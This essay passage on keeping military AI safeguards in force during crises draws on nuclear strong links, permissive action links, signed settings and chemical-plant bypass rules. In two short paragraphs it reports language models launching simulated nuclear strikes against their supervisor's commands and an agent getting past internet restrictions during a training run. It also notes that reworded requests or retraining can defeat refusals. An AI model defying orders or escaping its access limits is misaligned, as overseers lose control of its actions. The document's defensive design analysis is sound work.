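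A rival would have even more trouble checking an AI system's safety settings. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, contrast AI with the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, under which inspectors could tell a banned Soviet missile from a similar permitted one by measuring neutrons. No comparable measurement shows what safeguards an AI system has, so a government that kept its settings strict could not easily prove it, and a rival might loosen its own settings because it wrongly believed the government had already done so.

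A nuclear lock only has to stop people, whereas AI safety settings also have to restrain the AI itself. In simulations that Fujimoto and Benz describe, language models sometimes launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's commands. Those models are now old and the strikes were simulated, but in September 2026 an agent got past OpenAI's internet restrictions during a real training run. Nobody had loosened the restrictions beforehand.

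## Designing safeguards that hold in a crisis

In a crisis, people look for ways around safeguards that slow them down, but they have no such reason to bypass one that takes no time to satisfy. Modern American warheads, for example, contain mechanisms that prevent an accidental explosion and require no action from the crew until it arms the weapon.

### Strong links and weak links

On 24 January 1961, a B-52 carrying two nuclear bombs broke apart over Goldsboro, North Carolina. Weaver recounts in *One in a Million, Given the Accident* that the breakup and the fall damaged or activated three of the four safety mechanisms in one bomb. Only a low-voltage switch, still set to "safe", kept the firing signal from reaching the explosives. Such switches were not very trustworthy, because a loose wire in a damaged aircraft could supply the 28 volts needed to close them. In the late 1960s, engineers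 at Sandia assembled a "burned board room" to show managers and defence officials how unpredictably circuit boards, wires and switches behave in a fire.

The design that followed encloses the parts that can set off the weapon in a barrier that blocks electrical energy. The firing signal still has to get in, so a switch called a strong link guards the opening. It works like a combination lock and opens only to one pattern of long and short pulses, which lightning or a short circuit is extremely unlikely to produce. According to *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (Bellovin, 2004), the pattern has 24 bits, or about 16.8 million possibilities, and the switch locks up after a single wrong bit. The pattern isn't secret, because the strong link is meant to prevent accidents, not deliberate misuse.

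The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* says that modern requirements call for two independent strong links in each firing set. One opens only when a person enters a signal that the weapon cannot store. The other opens only when sensors detect the weapon's expected flight path.

A hot enough fire will destroy any barrier, including the strong link that blocks stray current. Designers therefore add a weak link, a part that the weapon needs to explode but that fails at a lower temperature than the strong link. The fire then disables the weapon before stray current can get through.

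The standard allows at most a one-in-a-million chance of a nuclear explosion in an accident. Nobody can test a single device to that level, but two barriers that each fail one time in 1,000 together meet the standard if they fail independently. Weaver warns that independence becomes harder to achieve as designs grow more complex.

A hurried crew gains nothing by tampering with these safeguards. Entering the signal is part of arming the weapon, and removing a strong link would mean opening the warhead, which would take far longer. By contrast, the parking distances of 1962 took up scarce space every day of the alert.

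The drawbacks of strong links arise in peacetime. Every added part can fail and leave a dud, and Weaver reports that the Army opposed an extra safety switch on missile warheads in the late 1950s for this reason. Strong links are also laborious to make. Sandia Lab News (2013) describes workers assembling the tiny parts by hand, sometimes with a microscope and tweezers. By 1990, more than two decades after engineers had first recommended the new design, only half the stockpile had it. Strong links therefore let the military argue about safety during peacetime budgeting instead of during a crisis, which can delay the safeguards by years but leaves time to think.

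Refusals trained into an AI model share some of these advantages. They add no step for the operator, and an officer cannot switch them off during a shift, whereas an administrator can disable a separate filter in minutes. But training only makes a refusal likely, and engineers cannot analyse a trained refusal as they can a 24-bit pattern. A cleverly worded request may get past it, and anyone with a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can retrain the model. A model may also refuse a legitimate request, which gives users a reason to want the limit removed.

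A separate filter is easier to test and repair than safeguards built into the model, so it makes sense to use both. They provide two layers of protection only if they fail for different reasons, and a filter built from the same model may miss the same things.

The closest AI equivalent of a strong link is leaving out a connection altogether. A system that assesses threats but has no electronic path to the launchers cannot fire them, whatever its settings. The OpenAI agent that reached an outside chatbot in September 2026 must still have had some route out. The drawback of leaving out the connection is that a person has to relay each decision. If that takes too long in an emergency, somebody may build the missing connection.

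### Keeping part of the key elsewhere

Blair showed that Minuteman crews have needed an unlock code that arrives with the launch order since 1977. Crews cannot bypass the code by agreeing among themselves, and a local commander cannot waive the requirement. Blair and colleagues also describe a selective code that lets crews fire only the missiles named in the order, because they have the keys for additional weapons but not the codes.

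If communications fail, however, crews with a valid reason to fire cannot do so. A president who fears such a failure has a reason to send the universal unlock code early, which would weaken the safeguard while communications still work.

Having more ways to send the code reduces this pressure. Wiese reports that Minuteman missiles can be set to accept radio commands from an airborne command post, which could launch them even if every crew below ground were compromised. But extra links help only if they are truly separate, which the warning lines of 1961 were not. Each link is also another route that an intruder might use.

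The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic showed the drawbacks of letting either the supplier or the user alone control AI safety settings. One way to share control is for the supplier to prepare a few permissions in advance, each covering one function of one system for a short time. A senior official outside the unit using the system would hold them and decide when to release one. Nobody would have to reach the company during an attack, and permission to track missiles would not also unlock help with cyberattacks. The White House memorandum of June 2026 seems to leave room for such an agreement.

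Designers also have to choose what happens when the link to that official fails. If the strict setting stays in place, an enemy can't loosen it by jamming the radio, but could jam the radio to block a legitimate relaxation. Kennedy accepted the equivalent risk for the small Jupiter missile force in Turkey.

### Locks that resist tampering and guessing

Bellovin quotes a weapons designer who thought bypassing a permissive action link should be about as complex as "performing a tonsillectomy while entering the patient from the wrong end". Public descriptions cover only part of how these locks achieve this, and Bellovin labels parts of his account as hypotheses. As he understands it, the lock interrupts a path the weapon needs in order to work. The lock does not contain the vital secret, so a thief who takes it apart cannot learn how to arm the weapon. According to the Department of Defense,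 some weapons also have a system that senses an attempt to reach critical parts and automatically damages or destroys those parts.

The weapon also disables itself permanently after too many wrong codes. Without this limit, a thief who took ten seconds per attempt could try all 10,000 possible four-digit codes, like the one in Agnew's demonstration, in about 28 hours. Trying every six-digit code would take 116 days. If the lock allowed only ten attempts, the thief's chance of finding the code would be one in 1,000 with four digits and one in 100,000 with six, however long he had.

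The drawback of a lockout is that a frightened crew, or an enemy who enters wrong codes on purpose, could ruin the weapon. A large nuclear force can withstand the loss of one bomb, but if many sites depend on one AI system, a lockout could leave all of them without it.

The same ideas apply to an AI system's safety settings file. A digital signature is a mathematical stamp that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The system can refuse to load any settings without a valid signature. The machine can check signatures without storing the secret key, so an intruder who searches it will not find the key needed to sign new settings. Bellovin suspects that the need to authenticate arming codes led the National Security Agency to invent digital signatures in the 1960s, though he found no proof.

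Signed settings do not stop an administrator who can replace the program that checks them or run a copy of the model on another computer. For access control, Bellovin advises finding the one path that every use must take and blocking it. If the model runs only on the supplier's servers, the check can go there. If a ministry has its own copy, it may be better to put the check in the weapon, which could reject commands from any system without validly signed settings.

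Guessing is also a problem for misuse filters, because a user can keep rewording a forbidden request. If a filter catches 99 percent of attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 5 percent after five attempts and 87 percent after 200. Suspending users after repeated refusals therefore helps, but there must be a quick way to restore access for legitimate users whose requests were wrongly blocked.

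### Deciding beforehand what to relax

After the 1962 alert, the 25th Air Division decided it needed to list its peacetime restrictions and work out which ones were unnecessary at a higher state of alert. McMullen and colleagues report that at the end of December the division was still asking whether units could disregard part of the maintenance manual, what training should continue through a long alert, and how long radars could run at full readiness without preventive maintenance. Such questions are easier to answer in peacetime, when people have time to find out why each rule exists.

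The division expected this to be a big job, and someone would have to repeat it as equipment and rules changed. There is also a less obvious danger. The division wanted the catalogue so that it could react more quickly, and a list of rules that commanders may drop encourages them to drop them all. A safer catalogue would also name the rules that stay in force and say what replaces each relaxed one. For an AI system that helps with air defence, it might look like this:

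| Setting | Normal | Raised alert | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning threshold | Strict | Strict | Looser only with extra staff to check reports |
| Confirmation before firing | Two people | One person | One person |
| Permitted targets | Missiles and drones | Missiles and drones | Crewed aircraft only with a senior officer's approval |
| Logging | Full | Full | Full |

The first two rows depend on each other, because loosening the threshold while also removing one of the people who check reports would multiply the danger. A catalogue can prevent that combination, which separate waivers from separate offices might allow. It will be less useful in an unforeseen emergency, when a commander will need some way to ask for an exception.

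### Waivers that expire

Chemical plants regularly have to bypass safety systems, for example to test a sensor or repair a valve, so the industry has detailed rules for doing it. Elliott's *A bypass by any name is risky. Time for a rethink?* quotes many requirements from IEC 61511, an international standard for the automatic systems that stop a process before it becomes dangerous. The paper promotes a company's bypass software, but the requirements it quotes are useful regardless of the product's merits.

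Under the standard, keys or passwords must protect bypass switches from unauthorized use. A plant may keep running with a protective device bypassed only if a hazard analysis has found that other measures reduce the risk enough. Operators must know how long the bypass may last and what to do before removing it. A clause quoted by Instrumentation Tools also requires every bypass to be authorized, visibly indicated and logged. The standard's notes suggest, but do not require, enforcing time limits and capping the number of simultaneous bypasses.

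Under rules like these, the 1962 waiver that allowed nuclear-armed interceptors to be parked closer together would have needed an end date and a compensating measure, perhaps the sandbag barricades that Air Defense Command was already putting around its storage buildings. With a log, the 25th Air Division would not have had to search for forgotten restrictions.

CCPS's *Temporary Instrumentation and Controls Bypass*, guidance from a chemical industry safety centre, urges caution about authorizing bypasses when a plant is unstable and could have an accident. Armed forces do the opposite in an alert, relaxing rules because the situation is unstable. The difference is reasonable up to a point, since a plant manager can usually shut down and a commander cannot. But relaxing a rule in an alert still removes its protection when tired crews are most likely to need it.

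Requiring a second person's approval helps only if that person might say no. A deputy who shares the commander's fears and depends on his good opinion probably won't. In 1962 the Joint Chiefs waived their own ban on nuclear flights, whereas the later request to make such flights routine went through several agencies. A useful second approver would be accountable for accidents rather than for readiness. Getting this approval takes time, and in an attack the approver may be impossible to reach.

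CCPS recommends that when a plant has to suspend protections during start-up, a timer should automatically restore them after a set period. AI settings could work the same way. A signed file could contain both the relaxed setting and its expiry time, after which the system would automatically return to the stricter setting. For a setting relaxed during an attack, a few hours would be a better initial limit than the year that the June 2026 memorandum allows for its exceptions.

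Restoring a protection at the wrong moment can also do harm. The software that Elliott describes stops an operator from removing a bypass when that would unexpectedly shut down the plant. Similarly, a human confirmation step that reappeared during a missile attack could lead to deaths. The system should warn the crew well before the permission expires, so that the second authority can extend it if necessary. Each extension should be as short as the first permission, or the waiver will become permanent in practice.

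### Practising with the safeguards on

On 26 October 1962, four days into the alert, the 25th Air Division's region cancelled all its exercises and evaluations. McMullen and colleagues give no reason for the decision, though the division knew from experience that its combat centre would lose proficiency without live practice. Commanders also lost a chance to find out which procedures actually slowed them down.

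An exercise with every safeguard in place shows how long each one takes. Blair and colleagues say that crews need two to seven minutes to arm, target and fire land-based missiles, and that submarine crews need 15 to 20. If drills show that comparing a code takes ten seconds of that time, an officer has little reason to skip the check. Such exercises also measure d in the earlier decision rule, the added chance that a safeguard blocks or fatally delays a valid order, which a worried commander would otherwise have to guess.

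Drills with the safeguards on take longer and may produce worse scores, which tempts units to train without them. Large exercises can also alarm a rival, as Able Archer may have done. No drill fully reproduces the fear of a real attack, so drill timings are probably optimistic.

With AI, engineers can do much of this testing on recorded data. They can run the strict and relaxed settings on the same radar tracks and count the attacks and false alarms each reports. They should do this before anyone needs the relaxed setting, and repeat it whenever the supplier updates the model. The AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra without its cyber filters for a similar purpose.

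### A 90-second confirmation

Suppose an air defence warning system requires an operator to confirm each alarm before anyone fires. The operator spends 60 seconds collecting readings from several screens and 30 seconds judging them. During a crisis, the commander considers removing the confirmation step, ordering the operator to finish it in 30 seconds, or installing a display that shows all the readings together. With the new display, the operator would need only the 30 seconds for judging.

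The numbers here are invented. The crisis brings 10 real attacks and 100 false alarms. The time left to respond is equally likely to be anything from zero to five minutes. A response is late if confirmation takes longer than the time left, so a 90-second confirmation makes 30 percent of responses late and a 30-second one makes 10 percent late. The operator recognizes every real attack but wrongly confirms 1 percent of false alarms with the present procedure, 10 percent when rushed and 2 percent with the new display.

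| Option | Late responses | Wrong responses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep 90 seconds | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Remove the step | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Rush it in 30 seconds | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| New display, 30 seconds | 1 | 2 | 3 |

If late and wrong responses do equal harm, the new display is the best option, but only slightly better than the present procedure. Removing the step is disastrous. Rushing is also worse than doing nothing, because the operator has to decide before seeing all the readings.

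The ranking can change if one kind of error is worse than the other. Rushing beats the present procedure only if a late response does more than 4.5 times as much harm as a wrong one. Removing the step beats the present procedure only if that ratio is above 33, and beats the new display only if it is above 98. A commander using conventional interceptors to defend a city against nuclear missiles might believe that a late response is that much worse. If the response were a nuclear launch, a wrong one would be far worse than a late one, and the present 90-second procedure would be the best of the four options.

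The operator can do better by using the new display and spending any spare time on a second look. Suppose looking for the full 90 seconds, when there is time, cuts the error rate back to 1 percent. If false alarms appear to leave the same range of times to respond as real attacks, wrong responses fall to about 1.3 and the total to 2.3. Taking the full 90 seconds for every alarm is then better only if a wrong response does more than about seven times as much harm as a late one.

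These results depend on error rates that only testing can establish. Britain's Health and Safety Executive takes a similar view of chemical plants. Its *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* counts the operator's response to certain alarms as part of the safety function, along with the sensors and the equipment that acts. It gives no standard figure for the operator's reliability and warns that estimating it takes expertise. A commander who removes the human step therefore removes a component whose contribution to safety may never have been measured.

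If the AI system that raised the alarm also summarizes the evidence for the operator, the summary may repeat the mistake that caused the alarm. The screen should show the original sensor readings, including any that contradict the alarm, and indicate which readings are missing, even if that adds a few seconds.

### When a safeguard blocks what is needed

A safeguard that nobody can relax may cause a disaster. Strategic Air Command could have managed without the ten missiles that the two-center rule blocked at Malmstrom, but a ship might not survive if a safeguard prevented its only air defence system from firing at an unfamiliar missile. Designers cannot foresee every emergency, and the people facing one usually know more about it than the designers did.

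Blair and colleagues concede much of this, arguing that no command system can be both flexible enough for a limited nuclear war and proof against unauthorized launch. They recommend that the United States rely less on limited nuclear strikes instead of looking for a better lock. The equivalent for AI would be to keep it out of any task where the strict setting is too slow and the relaxed one is too dangerous.

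Another reply is that the harm from a blocked action depends on what else is available. CCPS recommends enough redundancy that a plant can repair one faulty safeguard without losing all its protection. On Minuteman, several crews can override a single crew that tries to stop an authorized launch. A navy that depends on a single AI system for defence has a problem even if the system never refuses anything, because it could also break down.

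Most of the designs here also let people relax a safeguard, but only in narrow, visible and temporary ways. Having an approved way to do this matters because people without one often find an unapproved one, as the German factory surveys suggest. An official release that takes two minutes leaves a record and can expire, which is probably not true of a crew's own workaround.

The objection still holds when a delay of minutes is too long and no backup exists. The strong link avoids this problem because a warhead that fails to explode in a crash is safe. Air defence has no equivalent safe state, since both firing and holding fire can kill people. A permanent block therefore makes sense for actions that no valid order could require, such as arming a warhead because of a short circuit. A limit on firing at crewed aircraft needs a way to lift it, because one of the aircraft may be attacking.
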